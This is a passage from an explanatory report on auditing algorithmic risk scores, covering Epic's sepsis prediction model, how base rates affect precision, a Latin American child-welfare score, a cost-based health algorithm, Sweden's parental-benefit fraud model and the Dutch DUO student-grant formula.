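| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Detection rate and sensitivity are other names for the true positive rate. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so the 5% precision in the last row means flagged patients were about as likely to develop sepsis as anyone else.

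Label leakage probably explains only part of the drop, since an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of Epic's drop may come from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, which affects any model. Using the first order as the cut-off is also strict, because in nearly half of the sepsis cases that order was for a lactate test, which a doctor can order without having diagnosed sepsis.

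A model that predicts poorly might still help patients if its alerts make staff act faster. Epic made roughly this argument after the 2024 study, when it told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published on the model's benefits in clinical use (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Some evidence supports this. In a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in 2019, doctors who could see the alerts gave antibiotics sooner, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective real world study finds Epic sepsis model speeds antibiotics*. Another hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it introduced alerts, but the comparison had no control group. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that result prone to bias, partly because staff looking harder for sepsis will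 find milder cases, which are less often fatal.

### Version 2

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition that combines signs of infection with organ dysfunction, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own records. Three 2026 evaluations tested this version on large numbers of patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Currey and colleagues, covered four health systems. Dutta and colleagues tested the model at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, tested it at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area, without local retraining.

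| Evaluation | Hospital visits | AUC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

These AUCs are in line with Epic's own figures for version 2, which range from 0.83 to 0.88. Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain the agreement. But the version without local training at Tufts did about as well, so the agreement is probably due more to Epic and the outside researchers now using the same definition of sepsis. The model also improved. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the old one had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%.

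But the AUC of 0.89 was high partly because 68% of the visits at Mass General Brigham were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them below a seriously ill patient. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

The results also still depend on how sepsis is defined. When Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against different definitions, the AUC was 0.94 with the one Medicare uses to judge hospital quality and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition. Precision was highest with Sepsis-3, the definition used in training.

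Both groups also repeated Kamran's test of timing, with better results than for version 1. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues saw no drop under Sepsis-3 with scores cut off at the first blood culture or antibiotic order. When they used the first lactate order as the cut-off, the AUC fell to 0.75, although a summary measure of precision rose. They describe this as no significant degradation, which seems generous.

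How early an alert appears to be depends on when the label says sepsis began. In the four health systems, correct alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. But in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patients met those criteria. Some of the model's early warnings may therefore arrive after a good clinician would have begun treatment. Sepsis-3 also counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so the label misses untreated cases.

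Tuttle and colleagues object to the usual way of computing the AUC, which gives each patient a single score. They had used it themselves, taking the highest score in the 8 hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. An evaluator can choose that 8-hour window only after knowing when sepsis began, and a false alarm two days earlier is not counted. They therefore also tested the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within 8 hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. When they simulated the common practice of muting alerts for 8 hours after the first, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms caused later correct ones to be muted.

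The other two groups also evaluated individual scores and found much higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.86, for sepsis within the next 4 to 12 hours. The difference may be due to local training, or to Tuttle and colleagues' method of calculating a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaging them. That method doesn't measure whether a model ranks new arrivals, who are at higher risk, above patients on their third day.

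Hospitals should test the model locally before choosing a threshold. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases at Emory's threshold. The Michigan evaluation also excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period.

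A single threshold can also affect age groups very differently. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 missed 65% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and set off false alarms for 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. Results varied less by sex and race. Wong and colleagues audited fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from each group's rate of sepsis.

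By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to figures Epic gave the researchers. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study.

### Why most flags are wrong when the outcome is rare

Even version 2 is wrong about most of the patients it flags, partly because few patients develop sepsis. Any score for a rare outcome has the same difficulty.

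Suppose a score has a detection rate of 80% and a specificity of 90%, where specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate. Apply it to 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the condition. The score flags 80 of the 100 people who have it. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 who don't, which is 990 people. Only 80 of the 1,070 flags are correct, or about 7%. The same score gives very different precision at other base rates:

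| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 3% | 240 | 970 | 20% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.3% | 24 | 997 | 2% |

In general, with base rate p:

Precision = (p × detection rate) / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Whatever the base rate, a flag from this score multiplies a person's odds of having the condition by 8. This is the score's sensitivity (80%) divided by its false-positive rate (10%). At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 8 to 99, which is still low. For half of its flags to be correct, the score could wrongly flag only 80 of the 9,900 healthy people, a specificity of more than 99%.

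The Tufts figures follow the same arithmetic. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, the detection rate was 62%, and specificity was 87.6%. In 10,000 stays, that gives about 203 correct flags and 1,199 wrong ones, which matches the 14.5% precision in the table.

At Tufts, a patient's odds of sepsis were 5 times higher after an alert than before it. In the Latin American child-welfare system that Eticas audited, an alert meant that a child's odds of separation from the family were about 15 times higher, so by this measure the child-welfare score was about three times as informative. But only about 4% of its alerts were correct, because separation was much rarer than sepsis, at 3 in every 1,000 children. Whether 4% is acceptable depends on what an alert leads to. A nurse can check on a patient in a few minutes, while a visit from child protection is a serious event for a family that has done nothing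 wrong.

The low base rate also affects how to read the system's 73% detection rate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that caseworkers who hear that the model is "94 percent accurate", a misreading of its AUC, may neglect children without an alert. If the audit's rates held for all 3.9 million children, the system would miss about 3,200 who were later separated from their families. But they would make up fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 3.7 million children without alerts. Lowering the threshold would identify some of them but also produce many more wrong alerts.

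### Who the child-welfare score flagged

The auditors used the predictions on the developers' test data to compare groups of children, and expressed the results as disparity ratios, where 1 means no disparity. The ratio for predicted high risk was 0.77 for children aged 3 and under and 1.8 for those aged 14 to 17. Citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to receive a high-risk prediction, but this does not show that foreign children are safer. Many migrants have no national identification number and are probably underrepresented in the agencies' records, and a model trained only on those records can predict low risk for a child because the agencies have recorded little about that child.

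The model also treated parents unequally, using 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Having any information about the mother on file roughly doubled the chance of a high-risk prediction, while information about the father was associated with a much lower chance. Children with a relative who had previous contact with the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. That may partly reflect real risk, but it also means one contact with the agency can draw attention to a whole family for years.

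Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude from this that the model worked in practice as a detector of poverty. Their figures don't quite establish that. They show that the score is higher for poor children, but not whether poor children without the outcome are wrongly flagged more often, or whether the score overstates poor children's risk of separation. The score could be accurately predicting the decisions of an agency that separates poor families more often. That may be no better for the families, but it would need a different remedy. Eticas had publicly raised the same concern when the government announced the system, so it began the audit with a hypothesis.

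To address some of these problems, the auditors advised the ministry to record indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation, so that it could monitor disparities without using this information in the score. They also recommended testing whether the model transfers from one territory to another, the kind of test that external validation provided for the sepsis score. For warning signs too rare to estimate statistically, such as substance abuse by the mother, they proposed explicit rules and a reserved number of interventions.

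### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

None of those changes would fix the label, which was separation from the family rather than harm to the child. The best-known study of this kind of error, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which the health systems treated as a proxy for need. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

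Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every few months and costs $10,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments and costs $4,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first patient higher. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients in the United States are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick members of racial minorities, and therefore cost more. The health score reflected that difference in cost.

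The score had large consequences because it controlled access to care. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the program automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those between the 55th and 96th to their doctors for a decision. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

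They could detect the error because they could also compare the scores with signs of illness in the patients' records. The model would have looked good if they had tested it only against cost. ProPublica had no such second outcome for COMPAS, since its data recorded arrests and not offences. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report one for the child-welfare score either. Their audit could show that the label differed from the harm, but not how many harmed children the score missed.

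The health score also shows that an owner can sometimes fix a score by choosing a better target. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. The review also notes that they studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and cautioned that other uses might differ.

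### How few audits reach the public

The health and sepsis studies appeared in journals, so other researchers could repeat their methods and Epic could respond publicly. Outsiders know of the unreleased child-welfare audit only from an anonymised summary that the auditors published six years later. Eticas also audited a national job-matching system in Latin America in 2020 and 2021, and that report was never published either.

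Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted published second-party and third-party audits of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty in a decade, and roughly ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They found no fully published audits in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, and three academic audits in India, all of commercial face or speech recognition services. In one of the few cases with clear consequences, court-ordered examinations in Buenos Aires in 2022 revealed that a facial recognition system meant for finding fugitives had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. A judge declared the system unconstitutional.

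The count is approximate because the paper describes no systematic search and the total depends on what qualifies as an audit. Some of the cases discussed are unreleased. The count excludes the authors' own thirteen lighter assessments and more than a dozen by GobLab, a Chilean university group. Including them would bring the total well past twenty. Even a total several times larger would be small compared with the number of systems in use.

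They attribute the gap mainly to money and incentives. They argue that their own audits were small and cheap, and that auditors will learn the necessary skills once someone pays for the work. But regulators rarely require audits of working systems, and as far as the authors know, none of the dozen or so institutions that provide most of the funding for AI in development makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion, with less than 0.5% for oversight. Lack of access is another obstacle, as Amnesty International found in Telangana. Funding audits would not by itself solve what the authors say is the hardest constraint they meet, which is that many agencies lack the staff or mandate to act on what a system produces.

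Leaving publication to the owner also distorts what the public learns. Of the two Eticas audits that the paper describes in most detail, only the less alarming one, on the Brazilian hospital system Robot Laura, was published. Medicine has had a similar problem. A 2015 study cited in the paper found that 57% of large, publicly funded cardiovascular trials in the United States reported a benefit before registration became mandatory, compared with 8% afterwards. The paper proposes that audit funders secure the right to publish in the contract, before anyone knows the findings.

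The authors would benefit if funders took their advice. The Eticas Foundation, which published the paper, is the nonprofit arm of an organisation that sells audits through its commercial practice, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The paper discloses both facts. Readers can check the paper's count by looking for audits it missed, but they would need the original report to check its account of the child-welfare system.

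## Sweden's parental benefit score: testing with a random sample

A hospital eventually finds out which of its patients had sepsis, whether or not the software raised an alert, but a benefits agency finds mistakes only in the claims it investigates and never learns of most of the others. If the agency uses a score to choose which claims to investigate, an auditor has no other investigated claims to compare them with.

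In 2017 Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, investigated some parents selected by a machine-learning model and others selected at random. Outsiders could then compare the two sets of results and show that the model selected women at more than 1.5 times the rate of men, although there was no sign in the random checks that women made more mistakes. The agency stopped using the model in the summer of 2025, during an inquiry by the data protection authority. The authority then closed its case without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

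### Why flagged cases are not enough

If the invented benefits agency investigated only the 210 claims it flagged out of 1,000, it could still calculate the precision for each group. It couldn't calculate a false positive or false negative rate, because it wouldn't know whether the other 790 claims contained 48 mistakes or 480. An auditor with only these records might conclude that group B is treated fairly, and would miss that group B's false positive rate is twice group A's.

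Investigating more flagged claims doesn't help, and training the next model on them can make the problem worse. If past investigations concentrated on one group, the records will contain many mistakes by its members and few by people who were rarely checked.

The solution is to select some claims at random, regardless of their scores, and check each one in full. The share with a mistake estimates the base rate, both overall and for each group. This takes caseworkers' time and inconveniences claimants who are not under suspicion, but many agencies have other reasons to do it. In a report to the government, Försäkringskassan (2025) lists regular random checks among its ordinary controls.

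### Getting the data from the supervisor

The model scored applicants for temporary parental allowance, which compensates parents who miss work to care for a sick child. The agency introduced it in 2013, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency sent the cases with the highest scores to a department that investigates suspected fraud.

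In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, tested the model and concluded that it did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the conclusion, saying it was unclear whether ISF's tests were accepted ways of measuring equal treatment.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) started asking the agency about its scoring in October 2021 and later worked with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Over three years, the agency refused nearly all of the journalists' dozens of freedom-of-information requests, usually arguing that disclosure would help people cheat. The journalists went to court twice. As a test, they requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it told them the figures were confidential.

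The journalists asked ISF for the data behind its 2018 report, and ISF released the dataset that the agency had refused to hand over. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and records whether each investigation found a mistake. Of these people, 1,047 were selected at random and 5,082 by the model. The journalists published the data and their code. Eight experts reviewed parts of the work, including Alexandra Chouldechova, who derived the equation at the centre of the COMPAS dispute.

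The data came in five versions, each broken down by one characteristic, and outsiders can't link them. An auditor can compare women with men and people of foreign background with people of Swedish background, but can't examine women of foreign background separately. The journalists also never got the code or the list of variables, so they could measure the disparities but not explain them.

### From two samples to a false positive rate

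To estimate a group's false positive rate, an auditor can take the number of wrong flags from the model's sample and the number of people without a mistake from the random one. Lighthouse Reports did this in four steps:

1. Multiply the group's share of the random sample by the total number of applicants in 2017, which was 977,730. This gives the size of the group.
2. Multiply that by the share of the group's random cases without a mistake. This gives the number of people who could be wrongly flagged.
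3. Count the group's cases in the model's sample in which investigators found no mistake.
4. Divide the third number by the second.

The table illustrates this for men and women. The group sizes are real estimates. The 20% mistake rate and the counts of wrong flags are invented, but they give a ratio close to the published one.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the random sample | 43.94% | 56.06% |
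| Estimated applicants | 429,614 | 548,116 |
| Without a mistake, if 20% made one | 343,691 | 438,493 |
| Wrongly flagged (invented) | 800 | 1,740 |
| False positive rate | 0.23% | 0.40% |

Both rates are far below 1% because the model selected only about 1 applicant in 190. The absolute rates depend on the journalists' assumption that the model scored all 977,730 applicants and that the dataset contains everyone it selected. The ratio of 1.7 between the groups doesn't depend on the number of applicants, which cancels out. If the model selected more people than the dataset contains, both rates would rise in proportion and the ratio would stay the same, as long as the dataset is typical of everyone selected.

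The random sample is the weaker of the two. It contains about 460 men and 587 women. If a fifth of each group made mistakes, chance could shift the measured gap between their mistake rates by about 5 percentage points in either direction. So even though the sample shows that women don't make more mistakes, the true rates could still differ by a few points.

This matters less for the false positive rate, because most people made no mistake and a few points either way hardly change how many did not. The figures in the table give a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 1.45 to 2.0. Some of that width comes from the journalists having to estimate how many applicants were women. The agency knows the exact number and could use it to narrow the interval to about 1.5 to 1.9 without investigating anyone else. Measures that depend on the mistakes themselves are less certain, because only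 about 210 people, a fifth of the 1,047, made one.

The journalists tested whether the gaps could be due to chance by resampling their data 10,000 times with replacement and counting how often a gap changed direction. They report significant differences on every definition, though the test is one-sided and so a little lenient.

Resampling assumes that caseworkers check random and flagged cases equally thoroughly, and it can't correct for any difference. A caseworker who knows that the software has flagged a parent may investigate further and find mistakes that a routine check would miss. The model would then look more precise than it is, and the estimated number of wrong flags would be too low.

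### Results on each definition

Each figure below is the rate for the first group divided by the rate for the second. A person has a foreign background if they, or both of their parents, were born abroad.

| | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
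| Income below / above median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The model was also more likely to miss mistakes by men, people of Swedish background, graduates and people with above-median incomes. But it missed nearly all mistakes in every group. If a fifth of applicants had made a mistake, even 5,082 correct flags would have caught less than 3% of those mistakes.

Women fared worse than men on every measure in the table. The model selected them more often, wrongly flagged them more often, and was right less often when it flagged them. Northpointe could defend COMPAS by pointing to different base rates, but the Swedish agency can't easily use that defense for women, because the random sample shows no difference in base rates between women and men.

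For the other three characteristics, the order reverses when the measure is precision. Flags on people of foreign background were correct 1.2 times as often as flags on people of Swedish background, and the gaps by education and income were similar but smaller. By Northpointe's standard, people of Swedish background, graduates and better-paid parents are therefore the ones with grounds for complaint.

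At least one of these gaps partly reflects a real difference in how many parents had made mistakes. The model selected low-income parents 2.97 times as often, and its flags on them were more often correct, so they received less than 2.97 times as many wrong flags per parent. Yet their false positive rate, which divides wrong flags by the number of parents who had made no mistake, was more than 3 times as high. This is possible only if a smaller share of low-income parents had made no mistake.

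Lighthouse Reports also tested for equal burden, a definition of fairness that takes base rates into account and was proposed by researchers including Eike Petersen. Under this definition, a group that makes 60% of the mistakes in a random sample should make up 60% of the people flagged. ISF had used a similar test, but compared the random sample with the mistakes the model found instead of with everyone it flagged. The model failed both versions. Women, people of foreign background, people without a degree and people with below-median incomes were all overrepresented compared with their share of the mistakes in the random sample.

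A good model can fail this test too. It might select only the riskiest half a percent of applicants, and very high risks might be more common in one group than its overall mistake rate suggests. Flags on that group should then be correct at least as often as other flags. They were for foreign background, education and income, so this explanation is still possible there, but flags on women were correct less often. The evidence of unfair treatment is therefore strongest for sex, even though it has the smallest gap in selection rates of the four characteristics.

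### The agency's own fairness test

After ISF's report, the agency designed a procedure of its own for checking equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports obtained a description of it through a freedom-of-information request. It has three steps:

1. Compare the group's share of the random sample with its share of the cases the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency checks nothing further for that group.
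2. If it fails, compare the group's share of the selected cases with its share of the mistakes found among them. The group fails again if the two differ by more than 10 percentage points.
3. If it fails both steps, the values unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

The journalists applied the first two steps to the 2017 data. Only graduates failed the first step, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second. The procedure would therefore have cleared the model that ISF had found unequal.

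The limits in the first step are very wide. If two groups each make up half of the applicants, the model can select one of them at just under three times the rate of the other. The income gap, at 2.97, would fall just inside that limit if half of the applicants earned less than the median. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model fails the test for sex only when their share of the selected cases falls to 22%, or about 3.5 women for every man. Women actually made up 56% of the random sample and roughly 66% of the selected cases, far below the 78% at which the model would fail.

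The second step is a loose test of precision. If two groups each account for half of the flags, flags on one group could be correct 40% of the time and flags on the other 60%, and both groups would still pass. A small group has even less protection. If it makes up 10% of the flags and all of those flags are wrong, its share of the mistakes found is zero, which is exactly 10 points below its share of the flags, so it still passes.

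Lighthouse Reports raises two further objections. The agency skips the second step for any group that passes the first, so it could select two groups at equal rates without noticing that most of its flags on one of them were wrong. The agency also tests one characteristic at a time, so women and people of foreign background could each pass even if women of foreign background fared much worse than either group.

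The procedure starts from a random sample, which is the right data for the purpose, but its thresholds are too loose. An agency could tighten them in an afternoon. The agency confirmed to the journalists that it uses the procedure, but refused to release any results or say how often it has done so.

### Counting mistakes as fraud

ISF's dataset records mistakes but doesn't show whether a parent lied or misread the form. The agency needed that distinction for its public estimates of fraud. It has said that it wrongly pays out SEK 1.3 billion (€113 million) a year in this benefit, including SEK 800 million to parents who cheat on purpose.

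Those figures come from a random sample of applications, in which caseworkers checked each day of benefit. They found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of the applications. The agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, although the caseworkers didn't investigate intent.

The number of wrong days is a poor guide to intent. A parent who misunderstands a rule will probably make the same mistake every day the child is ill, while a parent who invents a single sick day doesn't count as a fraudster. The number of cases counted as fraud also depends heavily on the cut-off. Nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes count as fraud under the two-day rule, but Lighthouse Reports calculates that just over 6% would under a four-day rule. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two days, again saying that the answer would help people cheat.

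Few accusations of fraud end in a conviction. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 of them to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. The agency therefore suspects intent far more often than anyone proves it. Fraud may still be common, because prosecutors drop cases they can't prove and a criminal court requires strong evidence of intent. Lighthouse Reports goes further and calls the fraud epidemic invented, but the evidence doesn't support that, since nobody has measured how many of the mistakes are deliberate.

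### What the agency and the authorities did next

The agency did not dispute the journalists' results or method. It said being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision, a defence that Britain's benefits agency also uses. Lighthouse Reports replied that payments are delayed during investigations and that some parents had been left without money for essentials. When the journalists asked why the agency had an equal treatment procedure if selection harms nobody, it said only that having one was "appropriate". In its May 2025 report to the government, the agency also warned that staff tend to follow a system's output uncritically, which further weakens its defence.

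The agency also argued that its models are more accurate than random selection. That is probably true, but it doesn't resolve a complaint about which parents the errors harm.

Politicians were reluctant to intervene. Socialdepartementet's *Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (2025), the social insurance minister's answer to a parliamentary question, points out that staff check every flagged case by hand and that a recent change in the law expressly allows the agency to use personal data in its controls. The minister assumed that the agency was applying the law correctly, although its own data protection officer had questioned the system's legality in 2020.

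The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons. IMY asked what data the agency processed, how it used any algorithm, and whether it had assessed the risks to privacy. It planned to ask more precise questions about legality later.

The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the machine-learning profile a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the authority closed the case that November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. It did not plan to bring the model back because it now received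 other data, including absence data from employers, that it expected to be fairly accurate. With those data, the agency can check directly whether a parent was off work, which seems a better basis for an investigation than the parent's resemblance to people who made mistakes in the past.

No court appears to have ruled on the model. Claimants could hardly bring a case, since the agency didn't tell them that an algorithm had selected them. They can complain to Sweden's Equality Ombudsman, but *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by the national audit office, Riksrevisionen, on Försäkringskassan and six other agencies, found that the ombudsman's investigations of alleged ethnic discrimination in these agencies' decisions had led to no criticism, compensation or court judgment. The report cites ISF's 2018 study as part of the evidence that official decisions differ systematically between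 groups.

The agency still uses risk profiles in other benefits. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes one for sickness benefit that compares payments with employers' declarations. It also describes a pilot aimed at the 8% who the agency says are responsible for 80% of deliberate wrong payments. According to the agency, cases from the pilot lead to larger repayments and more police reports than its ordinary controls do. But a police report is weak evidence of intent, and the 80% figure cannot be more reliable than the agency's method of telling deliberate wrong claims from honest mistakes.

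Before using a profile, the agency screens it for indicators that could lead to discrimination. According to Riksrevisionen, the agency is still developing a method for checking whether profiles already in use discriminate indirectly. ISF ran such a check eight years earlier, with data the agency already had. It isn't clear how the method being developed relates to the procedure the agency told journalists it was using.

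Several of the seven agencies told the auditors that they didn't know how to look for ethnic discrimination without breaking data protection rules, though most had not looked into what the rules allow. Only the police had searched for signs of discrimination by comparing outcomes. Riksrevisionen notes that a person's country of origin doesn't always count as sensitive personal data, and suggests grouping people by their own and their parents' region of birth. In its reply (Regeringen), the government agreed that discrimination could be going undetected and told the ombudsman to help agencies look for it.

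## Dutch student grants: finding bias without data on ethnicity

DUO, which pays student grants in the Netherlands, used a short formula from 2012 to 2023 to help choose students for fraud checks. The formula didn't use ethnicity, and DUO held no data on it, so like several of the Swedish agencies it had no ready way to check for ethnic discrimination. In 2024 the national statistics office supplied totals for groups of students. They showed that in 2014 DUO had selected students with a non-European background for checks 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Most of that gap arose when staff chose students by hand from the list the formula had ranked.

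### The formula and the list

Students who live away from their parents get about €2,000 a year more than those who live at home, so some register at an address where they don't live. To find them, DUO gave every recipient of the higher grant a score from 0 to 180. The formula appears in Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms:

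Score = education weight × (points for age and distance + correction)

The education weight was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those registered close to their parents generally got more points. The correction depended on mismatches in the student's recorded age and on how long the student had lived away. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, so a student with 60 points before weighting would be high risk in lower vocational education, with a score of 72, but not at university, with a score of 48.

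The formula used no machine learning. Employees chose the criteria around 2010 based on experience and common sense, and DUO set the weights using data on 934 students. DUO kept no record of how it had picked those students, so the weights may repeat the pattern of earlier checks.

Staff then worked through the list for each region, in principle from the highest score down. They skipped couples and students in shared student houses. They had instructions to look for students registered near their parents, young students living with relatives, and homes with less than 12 square metres per resident. They could also see each student's name. Inspectors visited the selected students at home and sometimes questioned the neighbours. DUO only had to show that misuse was plausible, while students needed hard evidence to clear themselves, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly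 catch students with migration background*.

The same investigation, by three Dutch newsrooms in 2023, produced the first figures on who was affected. The journalists approached 70 lawyers who had taken DUO to court, and 32 shared their numbers. In 367 of their 376 cases, or 98%, the student had a migration background. This was a strong hint of bias, but the measurement was rough because the lawyers judged their clients' backgrounds themselves, fewer than half of those approached shared numbers, and students who go to court may differ from the others whom DUO checked.

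The three criteria had been public since 2012, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO that the criteria might be biased. After a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the formula discriminated directly and concluded that it didn't. It doesn't seem to have considered whether education, age and distance might be proxies.

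### The first audit, without group data

DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit to investigate, so this was a second-party audit, but it was published. The auditors asked Statistics Netherlands for data on students' migration background but didn't receive it in time for their first report. They considered using the share of residents with a migration background in each student's postcode area, but decided against it because students choose where to live for different reasons from other people. A student in a neighbourhood where 40% of residents have a migration background doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of having a migration background.

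Without knowing anyone's origin, the auditors could still compare what the formula predicted with what staff did. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents but had a different address had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a home visit was 8.3 times the average. The likely reason is that DUO counted distance twice, once in the formula and again in the instructions to staff. This gap pointed to the step where the largest disparity later turned up.

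The auditors also used two random samples, which the government's audit service had helped DUO draw in 2014 and 2017 to estimate the rate of misuse. As in Sweden, random checks provide evidence that can't be obtained from flagged cases. But the samples were small. They included 387 and 293 students, with misuse rates of 3.6% and 3.8%, or only about 14 and 11 cases. The auditors found some support for using distance, but not enough for using age or type of education.

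### What the group totals showed

Statistics Netherlands has records of where residents and their parents were born. In May 2024 it linked these to DUO's records, and gave DUO and the auditors only totals by origin for groups of at least ten students, rounded to the nearest ten. A group might be, for example, university students aged 19 or 20 who lived 20 to 50 kilometres from their parents.

The table uses the results in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Each ratio is the rate for students with a non-European background divided by the rate for students of Dutch origin. Students have a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe, and are of Dutch origin if they and both parents were born in the Netherlands.

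| Rate compared | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk by the formula, among all grant recipients | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Selected by staff, among all grant recipients | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Selected by staff, among those rated high risk | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Selected by staff, among those rated lower risk | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Visited without any finding of misuse, among all grant recipients | 3.0 | not given |

The ratio of 6.2 reflects both the formula and the staff's manual selection, because it compares the share of each whole group that ended up on the list for a check, roughly 3.2% and 0.5%. If staff had selected students within each risk level at the same rate regardless of origin, the published counts imply that students with a non-European background would have been selected about 1.7 times as often as everyone else. Even if staff had taken every student from the highest risk category, the ratio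 would have been about 2.7. The manual step therefore explains more of the gap than the formula does.

The auditors found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced, but they did not study why the manual step had this effect. The instructions to skip student houses and look for young people who live with relatives could have produced much of it, because they will affect families differently. Erasmus Magazine describes a student whose Afghan mother was happy for her to move in with her older brother but not to rent a room. DUO found the arrangement suspicious. But Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the consultancy PwC, which investigated for the ministry, found that DUO had known in 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name".

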